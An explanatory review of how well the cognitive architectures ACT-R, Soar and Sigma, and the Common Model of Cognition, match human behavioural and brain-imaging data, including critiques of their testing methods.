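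The Common Model was tested against two alternatives. In one, procedural memory sent signals straight to working memory, whereas in the Common Model it controls the signals that other regions send there. In the other, every region was connected to every other, as if the brain had no fixed architecture. The Common Model outperformed both on all four tasks, with a probability of at least 0.99 each time.

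A larger test followed in 2021 with data from the Human Connectome Project, which scans healthy young adults. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease that uses the Common Model as its map of the brain, gives the number of participants as 200. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe its design. The tasks covered working memory, recognising emotions, decision-making, analogy, language, mathematics and inferences about other people. The six rival designs had the same five regions but different connections:

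- In three *hub-and-spoke* designs, all signals passed through one central region, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe.
- In three *hierarchical* designs, signals moved in stages from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different stage in each.

According to the study, as quoted in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, 2026), the Common Model "vastly outperforms all other architectures". Sibert and colleagues then compared the seven designs on 28 minutes of scan data from each of 168 people at rest, and the Common Model again performed best.

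Dynamic causal modelling can only rank the designs that researchers give it, so an untested design may be better. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, partly addressed this problem by inferring a network from the task data without specifying its connections in advance. The network shared many connections with the Common Model.

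None of this favours ACT-R, Soar or Sigma over the others. All three fit the Common Model's diagram, and Sibert and colleagues point out that the rival designs are not exact versions of any cognitive architecture. But the design with the basal ganglia as its hub comes from a proposal by Anderson, so its poorer performance in the comparison is evidence against the idea that all communication in the brain passes through the production rules. Anderson and colleagues had already rejected that idea as a literal description of the brain.

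The scans are also too slow to test much of the theory. The Connectome scanner recorded an image every 720 ms, long enough for about 14 cycles, so it could not show whether a cycle selects one rule or one operator. The pattern of connections does not show how the brain stores a fact or learns a skill either.

### Adding metacognition

The Common Model at first covered only routine thinking about a task, not *metacognition*, which is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing a mistake in one's reasoning or realising that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. In 2017 Rosenbloom named the lack of self-monitoring as a key gap. An example of self-monitoring is Sigma's ability to measure how surprising a situation is and how close it is to the agent's goal. Kralik, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2018) collected theories of metacognition from several disciplines as a starting point.

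Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, offer a specific design. Some architectures, such as Clarion, put a separate supervisor above ordinary thinking. Laird and colleagues propose that the same cycle should handle both, since an agent can reason about its own processing as soon as working memory contains information about it. This requires three additions to the Common Model:

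- *Reports on each part's processing.* A buffer might show that a retrieval failed, or how confident the agent should be in the result.
- *Episodic memory.* The agent can recall a sequence of its past situations and look for mistakes.
- *Hypothetical states.* The agent can reason about an imagined situation with its ordinary knowledge, without confusing it with the real one.

In one of their examples, a player of the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". The word is uncommon, and the player cannot remember seeing it as an answer. But it feels very familiar, so the player concludes that it was probably an earlier answer and rejects it. In another, an instructor tells a robot to put leftovers away more efficiently. The robot replays its memory of the job, notices that it closed the refrigerator door after each item and reopened it for the next, and learns to leave the door open while items remain.

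Soar already has most of what the proposal requires. Sigma has substates but no separate episodic memory. ACT-R would have to change the most. Its buffers show whether a retrieval succeeded, but a model gets no signal when it fails to find a matching rule. ACT-R also has no built-in way to represent imagined situations, so modellers reserve particular slots for them.

The proposal would also let an agent use some information that is now hidden from it. An ACT-R or Soar agent cannot read the activation of its own memories, although activation affects what it recalls. With a confidence signal, the ACT-R model of the sum could detect that its memory of the 5 was weak and add the ones column again.

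Laird and colleagues describe their examples in words and report no simulations. They also leave open what an agent would need to know to use these signals well. The same four researchers have another paper for a 2026 conference, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, which Soar's *Publications* page lists as in press. With two others, they had earlier proposed adding modules for emotion and for assessing one's own mental state in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024).

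*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) reports that few models yet test these ideas. It uses the Common Model and ACT-R to study the *metacognitive threshold*, the lowest level of stimulus at which a person becomes aware of a mental state. People can learn to lower this threshold reliably, and an architecture meant to cover metacognition should be able to explain how.

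## How closely does ACT-R match people solving problems?

The brain-scan studies of the Common Model test only its general layout. ACT-R makes much more detailed predictions, such as how long each response takes, where people look on a screen and when a particular brain region becomes active. Researchers have checked these predictions on tasks ranging from recognising a sentence to monitoring a simulated radar display. Ritter and colleagues point out that ACT-R began as a model of memory and is still strongest there.

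### Recognising sentences

ACT-R's recognition times for sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" correlated at 0.986 with those of Pirolli and Anderson's participants. Anderson and colleagues point out that this match comes from the activation values, not from the two parameters they estimated.

In the model, practice contributes about half the natural logarithm of the number of times the person has encountered the sentence. The words "hippie", "in" and "park" each receive a third of the person's attention. The constant of 1.5 in the formula for link strength came from earlier work by Anderson and Reder.

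If the person and the place each appear in three sentences instead of one, activation falls by two-thirds of ln 3, or 0.73, however much the participant has practised. Retrieval therefore takes about 2.1 times as long on both the first day and the tenth. Since practice speeds up every retrieval, the gap in milliseconds shrinks but does not close. About 4.3 times as much practice would make up for the extra sentences. The participants' times followed this general pattern. After enough practice, they recognised the sentences with shared words faster than they had first recognised the others, but on the tenth day shared words still slowed them substantially.

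The standard equations cannot explain why spreading practice out helps people to remember for longer. Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, describe how Pavlik and Anderson repaired this. Each use of a memory now has its own decay rate:

*d* = *c*·e^*B* + *α*

*B* is the base level at the moment of use. If the memory is already very active, the effect of the new use fades quickly, so a second session straight after the first adds little that lasts. The repair replaces the fixed decay rate with two numbers. Researchers have since estimated *α* for individual people and found that it stays much the same across sessions and materials, so it appears to measure how fast a person forgets.

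### Doing two tasks at once

In an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, people who named tones and pressed keys at the same time were only 11 ms and 4 ms slower at the two tasks than when they did each alone. In Byrne and Anderson's 2001 ACT-R model, the rules for the two tasks seldom compete. The length of each stage varies a little from trial to trial, so occasionally both rules are ready at once and the spoken response has to wait.

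The EPIC architecture, which can fire several rules at once, would also predict almost no delay, so this match does not show that people can fire only one rule at a time. A better test would make both responses ready at the same instant, when a one-rule limit should cause the longest delay. In 2002, Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry analysed this case, estimated a delay shorter than a full cycle and argued against a central bottleneck. In 2003, Ruthruff, Pashler and Hazeltine argued for one.

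A shorter cycle would reduce the disagreement. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* cites a neural model of the basal ganglia by Stewart and colleagues, in which a simple rule takes about 34 to 44 ms and a complex one 59 to 73 ms. A well-practised key press presumably needs only a simple rule, so the longest wait would come close to Hazeltine's estimate of 20 to 40 ms.

Ruthruff and colleagues compare the direct connections between cortical regions, which ACT-R leaves out, to jumper cables. A response that travelled through such a connection would not have to wait.

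### Learning a radar task from instructions

Those tasks take about a second. Anderson and colleagues also modelled a much longer one, a simplified version of a US Navy officer's job of identifying unknown aircraft on a ship's radar. Sixteen people memorised the instructions and then worked through ten six-minute scenarios on each of two days. Each scenario showed 40 aircraft, 32 of them identifiable. Participants identified an average of 12.1 aircraft in the first scenario and 30.4 in the last.

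To identify an aircraft, a participant clicks on it and looks for evidence. If it has the speed and altitude of an airliner, it is friendly and non-military. The participant can also request the aircraft's electronic signal, which may reveal its type. Recording the answer takes eight presses of the function keys. The keys' meanings change from one stage to the next and are shown at the bottom of the screen, so a beginner has to keep searching for the right key.

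Anderson and colleagues gave the model 13 instructions for this task, in simplified wording, rather than hand-written rules. They relied on production compilation to turn the instructions into rules as the model practised. A modeller who writes rules by hand also chooses the model's structure, and they wanted to remove this freedom, which a count of parameters does not include.

Two of the ACT-R model's settings were estimated for the task, the retrieval threshold and the time the model takes to understand a label on the screen (200 ms). The rest were defaults or came from earlier work.

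One interval shows how the model speeds up. After entering the type of aircraft with the F9 key, the participant presses F1 to save the answer. In the model's first attempts, 1.738 seconds pass between the two key presses:

| What the model does | Time |
|---|---|
| Requests the F9 press, returns to the main goal and retrieves the next instruction | 150 ms |
| Retrieves the instruction for selecting a key, and its first step | 150 ms |
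| Tries to recall where "save" is on the menu, fails, and retrieves the instruction for searching | 518 ms |
| Finds the lower left of the screen and directs attention there | 150 ms |
| Looks at the button, reads its label, recognises it and retrieves the last step | 620 ms |
| Prepares the other hand, which takes longer than using the same one again | 150 ms |
| Total | 1,738 ms |

By the end of the experiment the interval is 0.300 seconds. The location of "save" is now stored in the model's memory, and compilation has merged the steps for selecting it into one request for the F1 key. The remaining time is all movement, with the finger taking 150 ms to return, 50 ms to start the next press and 100 ms to complete it.

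Anderson and colleagues compared the model's times with the participants' at five stages of the task and found the match quite good but not perfect. They also ran the model without compilation, without its memory for locations, and without either. Both kinds of learning accounted for a large part of the improvement.

The researchers also compared where the model and the participants looked. Of the participants' eye movements, 51% went to places with no useful information or off the screen, where the model never looks. Excluding these, the researchers measured how the participants and the model divided their looking time between the radar display, the information boxes and the key labels. The match was very close while participants gathered information but weaker while they recorded their answers, when the model came to look at the radar display much more than they did.

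This is probably ACT-R's most impressive result on a complex task, because the model had to reproduce two days of learning and had little room for adjustment. However, the researchers chose the threshold and the reading time after seeing the data, so the result was not fully a prediction made in advance. They also translated the instructions themselves and assumed the model never forgot one.

*AI-augmented ACT-R modeling in real interfaces* (2026) uses a language model to convert ordinary written instructions into chunks. The modeller fixes the format and the list of possible actions beforehand, and the language model writes no production rules. In a spreadsheet task, the ACT-R model has to look at the instructions on the screen, retrieve the current step and search for the right object. A model that knew every instruction from the start would have an unfair advantage over a person, who must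 stop to read them.

### Planning moves in the Tower of Hanoi

Newell had warned that people can do the same task by different methods. Anderson and Douglass dealt with this in 2001 by teaching all their participants one strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, so the researchers knew how many subgoals each move required. Participants were slower and less accurate on moves with more subgoals. This supports the idea that people have to create and store these goals, although a model with a different kind of goal memory might show the same relationship.

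In 2002, Fincham and colleagues scanned people's brains during the same task, with one move every 16 seconds and an image every four. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex on both sides, and the premotor cortex became more active when a move needed more subgoals. The team had used an ACT-R model to find these areas, so the scans were not an independent test of it. But they were evidence against keeping all goal information in one place, and results like these helped persuade ACT-R's developers to separate the goal module from the imaginal module.

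### Turning module activity into a brain signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which reach their peak about five seconds after the brain activity that causes them. An ACT-R model produces a timetable of when each module is busy. To convert this into a predicted signal, researchers assume that every moment of activity adds a small response of a fixed shape:

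*H*(*t*) = *m*(*t*/*s*)^*a*·e^(−*t*/*s*)

Here *t* is the time since the activity, *m* sets the height of the response, and *s* and *a* set its timing and shape. With *a* = 7 and *s* = 0.63 seconds, for example, the response peaks after *a* × *s*, or 4.4 seconds. The predicted signal at any moment is the sum of all the responses still under way.

The exact curve depends on these three numbers, which researchers estimate separately for each region, but some comparisons hold whatever their values. If a module is busy for twice as long in one condition as in another, the area under its curve should be twice as large, and if it starts later, its curve should peak later.

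Qin and colleagues tested such predictions in 2003 with an invented form of algebra, in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual operators. Eight participants practised for five days and lay in the scanner on the first and last. They rearranged each equation in their heads, in zero, one or two steps, and then keyed in the answer. The model takes 200 ms for each change to the imagined equation. Each retrieval takes 650 ms on the first day and 334 ms on the fifth, a gain that comes entirely from stronger memories. The busy times for the two central modules are therefore:

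| | No steps | Two steps, day 1 | Two steps, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginal module | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Retrieval module | 0 s | 3.25 s | 1.67 s |

The brain scans also fit ACT-R's predictions. The parietal region responded even to equations that needed no steps, responded more to harder ones, and changed little with practice. The prefrontal region did not respond to the equations without steps, and its response to the others was weaker on the fifth day. The motor region's response kept the same shape, because every answer took five key presses, but it came later for harder problems. With three numbers estimated for each region and 72 measurements, the predictions did not differ significantly from the data.

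The model wrongly predicted activity in the basal ganglia, the proposed site of the production rules. In ACT-R, rules fire at about the same rate during a problem and between problems, so solving an equation should not raise activity there. But activity rose on the first day, by about the same amount for easy and hard problems, and did not rise on the fifth. The rise seemed to mark the learning of a new procedure, though Anderson and colleagues said they had no theory of why.

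### Which brain regions have held up?

*A central circuit of the mind* (Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, 2008) reviews the evidence for four brain regions that tend to become active together in complex tasks. In ACT-R, this happens because nearly every step of a problem involves choosing a rule, updating the goal, recalling a fact and changing the mental picture of the problem. Because the regions are active together, their roles are hard to tell apart, so the most useful experiments change the work of one module and leave the rest alone.

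The evidence is good for memory retrieval and the problem state. Linking more facts to a cue, lengthening the delay before a test or reducing repetition affects the prefrontal region for retrieval and usually not the other three regions. In another experiment, participants read some word pairs complete and filled in missing letters in others. The prefrontal region responded equally to both kinds of pair, but the parietal region for the problem state responded more strongly to the incomplete ones.

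An algebra study with children aged 11 to 14 examined all four regions. After a day of private tutoring, the children practised equations such as 3*x* + 0 = 12 and 7*x* + 1 = 29 for an hour a day over five days. By the fifth day, they solved two-step equations about as fast as they had solved one-step equations on the first, and the ACT-R model improved at the same rate. Brain scans showed that activity in each region matched the predictions for its own module better than those for any other module.

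The anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the frontal lobe, stood out because practice had almost no effect on its activity. The theory predicts this for the goal module, since the children kept the same strategy and only carried it out faster. By 2008 the researchers had therefore moved the goal module there from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where it was in the 2004 theory. Other researchers think the anterior cingulate detects errors or conflicts between responses. Anderson and colleagues replied that it responds to the number of mental steps even on trials without errors, and before the person has begun to respond.

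In simple experiments, the number of rules fired predicted activity in the basal ganglia well. In longer tasks, the head of the caudate nucleus, the part the researchers had chosen, showed bursts of activity at the start and end that the number of rules could not explain. Many other studies link this region to learning from reward.

These researchers had chosen the regions from earlier literature and their own experience. Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, used a less subjective method. They took ACT-R models of five earlier tasks, predicted the activity of each module, and looked for the brain regions whose activity best matched the predictions. They then tested those regions on different tasks, because a model can't be fairly tested against a region it helped to choose.

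| Module | Region in 2004 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Much the same place in 2008 and 2015 |
| Imaginal (problem state) | Posterior parietal cortex | Same area, but further forward in 2015 |
| Manual | Motor cortex | Much the same place in 2015 |
| Goal | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex from 2008 |
| Visual (objects) | Ventral visual pathway | A different region fitted best in 2015 |
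| Production rules | Basal ganglia | Activity does not follow the number of rules in longer tasks |

The new visual region responded when people followed a moving dot, and the old one responded more when they read letters. Borst and colleagues concluded that the old region corresponds more closely to ACT-R's visual module, and that the architecture needs another module for spatial processing.

Their first test used an invented arithmetic operation in which 4 $ 3 means 4 + 3 + 2. The model fit the participants' solution times well after the researchers adjusted the activation of its addition facts. It also explained 67% to 93% of the variation in the signals from the four new regions they examined.

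In the second test, nineteen people kept a cursor on a moving dot, counted high tones, or judged whether each letter matched the one two places before it, and sometimes did two of these tasks at once. The researchers made their predictions with a model from an earlier pilot study, which they did not adjust to the new data. The model predicted the main patterns in people's performance but made far more tracking errors than they did.

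But its account of what people were doing was wrong. In the model, the tone count and the letters compete for the single slot in the imaginal module. The model has to keep moving one of them into declarative memory and back, so combining these two tasks should produce the most activity in both the parietal and the prefrontal regions. In the scans, parietal activity was lower for the combined tasks than for the letters alone. Counting tones on its own did not seem to engage that region at all, perhaps because people just repeated the number to themselves. For the two new regions, the predictions explained only 8% and 26% of the variation.

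The researchers blamed the strategy they had given the model. A different strategy might fit the scans without any change to ACT-R, so the failure does not refute the architecture. But it shows that a model can produce roughly the right responses through the wrong mental steps, which response times and errors alone may not reveal.

### Finding the stages of thought

All of these tests start with a model and look for the brain activity it predicts. *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, a 2016 study by Anderson, Aryn Pyke and Jon Fincham, starts with the brain activity instead. According to ArtsJournal, the team scanned 80 people while they solved mathematical problems. One technique recognised patterns of activity across the brain, and another, a hidden semi-Markov model, estimated when each pattern began and ended on every trial. Estimating the timing of each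 trial separately avoids a problem that Anderson and colleagues had raised in 2008, which is that people work through longer tasks at different speeds, so researchers cannot simply line up the trials and average them.

The method found four stages, which the researchers called encoding, planning, solving and responding. Planning took longer when it was less obvious how to solve the problem, solving took longer when there were more calculations, and responding took longer when the answer was harder to enter. In *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019) later tested the method on a task whose stage boundaries they already knew, and it located them accurately.

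Modellers can use these stages to check whether an ACT-R model spends as long planning as people do, as well as whether it finishes when they do. But each stage includes many rules and retrievals, so the method cannot test individual 50 ms steps.

### Fitting particular people and jobs

Most of the tests above compare a model with the average of a group. Some recent models allow for differences between people, but they need more settings to do so. *ATIM* (2026) predicts how long operators take to act on the screens of a digital nuclear control room. It adds up visual, cognitive, motor and interaction times, much as ACT-R would, but its developers calibrate the numbers separately for each user group and type of task, which gives it far more freedom than the radar model had. They also used only successful actions and removed unusual times, so the results cover the speed of correct actions,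 not the mistakes that matter most in a control room.

Other researchers use individual settings to study reasoning. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) models how readers respond to a remark that seems too obvious to be worth making. They may infer that the event it describes is unusual for the person involved. The model chooses interpretations by their utility and tries them until one makes sense or its persistence runs out. Persistence can vary by reader, and the event's prior likelihood by story. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses ACT-R to estimate how long simple and sophisticated ways of interpreting a message take, to predict which of them people will choose.

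### The algebra tutors

The most widely used product of this research is a family of computer tutors for schools. Ritter and colleagues trace them to GRAPES, a program from the early 1980s that implemented an earlier version of the ACT theory. A tutor contains production rules for solving a problem, compares each of the pupil's steps with those rules, and offers help when the pupil goes wrong.

In the 1990s, Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues tested an algebra tutor in Pittsburgh high schools. Classes that used it scored about 15% higher than comparison classes on standardised tests, and about twice as high on tests of the skills that the course emphasised. However, the classes using the tutor also followed a new curriculum. In 2014, Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published a much larger randomised trial of the commercial version, which also came with its own textbook and teaching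 methods. They found no benefit in the first year a school used the course. In the second year, high-school pupils gained about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

These trials tested a whole course, so pupils might have gained from immediate feedback, extra practice or the new lessons. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use the material. No group of pupils used a tutor built on a rival theory of memory or skill, so the trials cannot show whether ACT's assumptions made any difference.

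## How closely do Soar and Sigma match people?

Researchers have compared Soar with people much less often than they have ACT-R, mainly because Soar's developers have concentrated on artificial agents. But Newell presented Soar as a theory of the human mind, and its learning mechanism came from an attempt to explain how people improve with practice. Anderson, John and colleagues report in *Production System Models of Complex Cognition* that by 1995 researchers had used Soar to model visual search, language comprehension, planning and problem solving, counting each decision cycle as 50 ms.

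### Deriving the practice curve from chunking

People get faster at almost any task with practice, and their times usually follow a power law:

*T* = *BN*^(−*a*)

*N* is the number of times the person has done the task, *B* is the time the first attempt takes, and *a* sets how quickly they improve. If *a* is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%, so going from one attempt to two brings the same proportional gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

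Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, explained the curve by assuming that people learn patterns at a steady rate and can handle one large pattern faster than its separate parts. Large patterns recur less often than small ones, so they help less often. The test case was an experiment that Seibel published in 1963. On each trial, some of the lights in a row of ten came on, and the participant pressed the matching buttons below. There are 1,023 possible combinations, and Seibel's data cover 76,725 trials, enough to go through them all 75 times.

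Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation took 13 processing cycles per trial plus 31 for each pattern. The table applies those cycle counts to a simplified example in which each pattern records which lights are on and which are off.

| Lights in each pattern | Patterns per trial | Cycles per trial | Patterns to learn at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 323 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 168 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 75 | 64 |
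| 10 | 1 | 44 | 1,023 |

Learning the 20 pairs saves 155 cycles per trial. The 64 patterns of five lights save another 93, and the 1,023 full patterns save only 31 more, so improvement is fast at first and then very slow. The simulated times made a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, as a power law does. Rosenbloom's *A cognitive odyssey* traces decades of later work on general learning mechanisms back to this law.

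The simulation was weaker evidence for Soar than the curve suggests. It ran on an earlier system, Xaps2, and chunking did not become part of Soar until 1984. The full model completed only nine trials with five lights because longer runs took too much computation, so a simpler program estimated the cycles for 72,633 trials. If that program had learned a pattern at every opportunity, it would have mastered the task in three or four passes through the combinations, while the human curve kept falling for 75 passes. Rosenbloom and Newell therefore let it learn at only 1% of its opportunities, a figure they did not derive from anything else.

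### What averaging hides

A smooth learning curve is also a weak test, because many kinds of learning produce one. *Applying an Architecture for General Intelligence to Reduce Scheduling Effort* describes a Soar program that learned to schedule work, and its reasoning effort fell according to the power law. This matches a general pattern but does not show that the program went through the same steps as any person. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) argues that the law hides the plateaus and slumps in real learning. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which group averages followed smooth power laws but individuals' curves looked very different.

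Nerb, Krems and Ritter (1993), in *Rule Learning and the Power Law*, gave the same scheduling task to people and to a Soar model. The task is to order five jobs, each of which goes through machine A and then machine B, so that all five finish as early as possible. One method that always works is to find the shortest time on either machine, run that job first if the time is on A or last if it is on B, and repeat with the remaining jobs. In an earlier study by the same group, 38 people each made 100 schedules, and none of them could state the method afterwards.

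The model has 401 rules but very little knowledge of scheduling. When it cannot choose the next job, it asks for advice. The 14 people in the new experiment could do the same. The model then looks for something that distinguishes the recommended job, such as the shortest time on machine A, and stores a rule that favours such jobs in similar situations. Sometimes the rule gives bad advice on a later problem, and the model has to reconsider and often ask for help, so its times vary irregularly. In individual runs of 16 problems, a power law explained 55% of the variation and a straight line 53%. When the researchers averaged four runs, a power law explained 95%.

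| | People | Soar model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest average | 99.4 s | 270 cycles |
| Fastest average | 36.3 s | 116 cycles |
| Reduction | 63% | 57% |
| Exponent of the power law (*a*) | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The model solves problems far faster than people do. At 50 ms per cycle, it would need 13.5 seconds for its slowest problems, while people took more than a minute and a half. To match them, each cycle would have to last between 313 and 369 ms, which is outside even the very wide range Newell allowed, with its upper limit of 300 ms. Nerb and colleagues conclude that the task is easier for the model than for people.

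They also write that the model improves more quickly than people do, but on this task the table shows the opposite. The claim fits their earlier study, in which people became 22% faster. But people in that study got feedback only after a complete schedule, and the 22% compares their first ten problems with their last ten. The model's 57% compares single problems, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

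The model's best result is its explanation of why one learner's times are so uneven. Part of that explanation does not come from Soar's architecture, because the modellers added a deliberate step that stores the model's advice as rules, which ordinary chunking would not have created.

### Quick responses and Cooper and Shallice's critique

Newell's 1990 book also applied Soar to responses that take less than a second, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. *Cognitive Architecture and Modeling Idiom* (Lallement and John, 1998) describes the standard sequence of steps he used. The person perceives, encodes, attends to and comprehends the signal, then intends a response, decodes the command and moves. Choosing the task is a separate step that usually comes before the trial. Only attending, comprehending, choosing the task and intending are Soar operators, so a response that needs three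 of them includes about 150 ms of thought, and perception and movement take up the rest.

Soar permits this sequence but does not require it, and a modeller could write a different one. Cooper and Shallice considered this a serious weakness. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, they concluded that Soar's methods were insecure, that the theory was poorly specified, and that it did not survive close empirical testing. They noted that the performance of Newell's quick-response models depended little on Soar's cognitive mechanisms. A similar criticism applies to the 1% learning rate in the practice simulation, because the modellers chose it.

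They also predicted that a Soar model doing two tasks at once would be up to 120 ms slower on the main task, because Newell's sequence handles one operator at a time. This prediction did not agree with the data they cited.

Lallement and John tested this with a task from research on aircraft displays. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a target. At random moments an arrow appeared lower on the screen for one second, and they pressed a key to show which way it pointed. Twenty-four people did the task with different distances between the target and the arrow. Lallement and John built a Soar model that followed Newell's sequence and compared it with two existing models that could start more than one action in a cycle, one in EPIC and one in an experimental version of Soar. All three models came within 10% of the human data on average, for both tracking error and response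 times.

The one-at-a-time model kept up because Soar separates selecting an operator from applying it. For example, it selects "move joystick" while the hand is still finishing its last movement. Two cycles later, before the hand is free, it detects that its eyes have left the cursor, so it drops the joystick operator and looks back. An earlier version that did not use this separation made twice as many tracking errors.

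This is a good answer to the 120 ms objection, but Lallement and John accept most of the broader criticism. Thinking determined only 20% to 30% of the models' response time. The rest depended on perception and movement, and all three models borrowed the same timings for these from EPIC. More than a third of the thinking cycles in each model were idle. Small details of the programs also mattered. One rule in the EPIC model, a shortcut for when the same arrow appears twice in a row, lowers the average response time by 25 ms. The modellers also revised all three models until they fit the data, so the close match was not a prediction.

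Lallement and John doubt that any single task can distinguish the architectures. Very fast tasks depend mostly on the eyes and hands, and slower ones give people room to use different strategies. Lallement and John prefer Newell's solution of modeling many tasks to see which architecture can account for all of them.

That solution makes it hard to say when Soar has failed. Newell's defence drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists may protect a theory's core by revising its other assumptions, as long as the revisions lead to new discoveries. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, Cooper (2007) agrees that an architecture can make scientific progress in this way even if no single experiment could refute it. But he finds that Soar followed Lakatos's principles only loosely.

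### Reasoning, sentences and word associations

Soar's models of slower thinking are meant to explain people's mistakes. Newell's book includes models of people solving a letter-arithmetic puzzle and *syllogisms*, in which a person draws a conclusion from two statements. Many people who hear "all the bakers are cyclists" and "some of the cyclists are singers" conclude that some of the bakers are singers. This does not follow, because the cyclists who sing may not be bakers.

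Thad Polk and Newell developed the syllogism work into a fuller model in 1995. They proposed that people without training in logic reason mainly with the skills they use to understand language. People imagine a situation that fits the statements and try to describe it. If they cannot reach a conclusion, they reread the statements and try again. They make mistakes because they imagine only one of the situations that the statements allow. Polk and Newell compared the model with individuals as well as groups, changing its settings to reflect how each person interpreted words such as "some". Those settings improve the fit, but they also leave less for Soar itself to explain. Another architecture could reason through language in the same way.

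Richard Lewis's NL-Soar, from the early 1990s, models why some grammatical sentences defeat readers. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and cannot recover when they reach "fell". NL-Soar can repair some early misreadings but not this kind. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is hard for a different reason, because readers must hold three nouns in memory before reaching any of their verbs. Soar's unlimited working memory would hold all three easily, so Lewis added a limit of two items in the same grammatical role. This limit, which is not part of Soar itself, lets the model predict which arrangements should cause trouble, making it more precise than a general claim that long sentences overload memory.

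Laird cites two more recent works as detailed models of human behaviour. One is a 2022 model by Jule Schatz, Steven Jones and Laird of the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". In the model, the three words spread activation through semantic memory, and the model retrieves the most active candidate. The researchers tried several large databases of word associations and several versions of the retrieval process to see which combination had difficulty with the same problems as people.

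They concluded that a problem is hard when the links from the three words to the answer are missing, or weaker than the links to wrong answers. Difficulty therefore depends on the contents of a person's memory as well as the retrieval process. This is one of Soar's more direct comparisons with human performance. However, Soar took spreading activation from ACT-R, so the result supports a theory of memory that the two share.

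### Slowing Soar down to human speed

Soar uses a learned rule immediately, while ACT-R has to create it several times first. In *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R*, Kennedy and Trafton ran both on problems drawn repeatedly at random from a set of 30, each of which takes a single block move. Soar learned its last rule on problem 15 and finished with eight. ACT-R was still learning at problem 1,751 and finished with 34 to 37. Part of this gap is unrelated to learning speed, because Soar's rules covered any blocks in the right arrangement, while ACT-R's named particular blocks, so it needed a separate rule for nearly every problem. But ACT-R also moved gradually from trying moves, to recalling earlier solutions, to acting without recall, which is similar to the stages psychologists describe in people, whereas Soar went straight from searching to using its rules.

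The other work Laird cites is Bryan Stearns's 2021 dissertation. According to Soar's *Publications* page, it is about PRIMs, Niels Taatgen's theory of skill learning. The theory breaks skills into tiny steps that are not specific to any one task, such as copying an item from one place in working memory to another. Practice joins these steps into larger units, which a person can reuse in other tasks. For this work, Stearns made Soar learn each rule several times before using it.

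This is an admission that Soar's original form of chunking learns too fast to describe how people acquire skills. Rosenbloom and Newell had the same problem in 1982, when they restricted their program to 1% of its opportunities to learn. The number of repetitions is also another setting that a modeller can adjust to fit the data. And the change makes Soar learn more like ACT-R, so a good fit is evidence for gradual learning in general but provides little evidence about impasses and substates. The revised version will better meet Lakatos's condition if it also predicts how far practice on one task helps with another, rather than only fitting the curves it was changed to fit.

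The concession does not affect Soar as a system for building agents, because a robot that has worked out a correct answer gains nothing by having to work it out five more times.

### Performing well is a different test

Many of Soar's best-known successes are of this practical kind. TacAir-Soar's simulated fighter pilots flew in large military exercises alongside human pilots. Their makers wanted them to act like real pilots to make the exercises realistic, but did not need them to match people's response times or errors. Kennedy and Trafton note that TacAir-Soar had thousands of rules and could run for hours but did not learn. Ustun and colleagues list other Soar characters, including helicopter pilots and an opponent in the computer game *Quake II*, and say that none of them learned or used probabilistic reasoning.

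A simulated pilot that makes sensible decisions shows that Soar can hold a large body of expert knowledge and apply it in time. It is much weaker evidence about the human mind, because the programmers supplied the tactics and another system with the same tactics might fly the same way. Good performance can even count against a model of a person, since a simulated pilot that never forgets an instruction may be useful in an exercise but is a poor model of a tired human pilot.

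### Sigma has little human evidence

Researchers have hardly compared Sigma with human data. Rosenbloom put functionality first, and the project's published work mostly demonstrates what the system can do. The publication titles listed by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies cover memory, mental imagery, speech recognition, reinforcement learning and two-player games. Ustun and colleagues judged their Frozen Lake agent by how often it reached the goal, and their searching agent by whether it found its item. Neither result shows whether people would behave the same way.

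Sigma's makers argue indirectly for its realism. Ustun and colleagues point out that simulated characters are hard to validate, and that a modeller who starts from a validated architecture has to check only the knowledge added for the task. They suggest that mapping an architecture onto the Common Model of Cognition provides "validation of a sort", since the Common Model reflects a consensus and has some support from brain scans.

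Rosenbloom and his co-authors based the Common Model partly on Sigma, so a resemblance between the two is not independent evidence that Sigma matches people. The brain scans, including those from the Human Connectome Project, also do not show that Sigma matches people better than ACT-R or Soar does.

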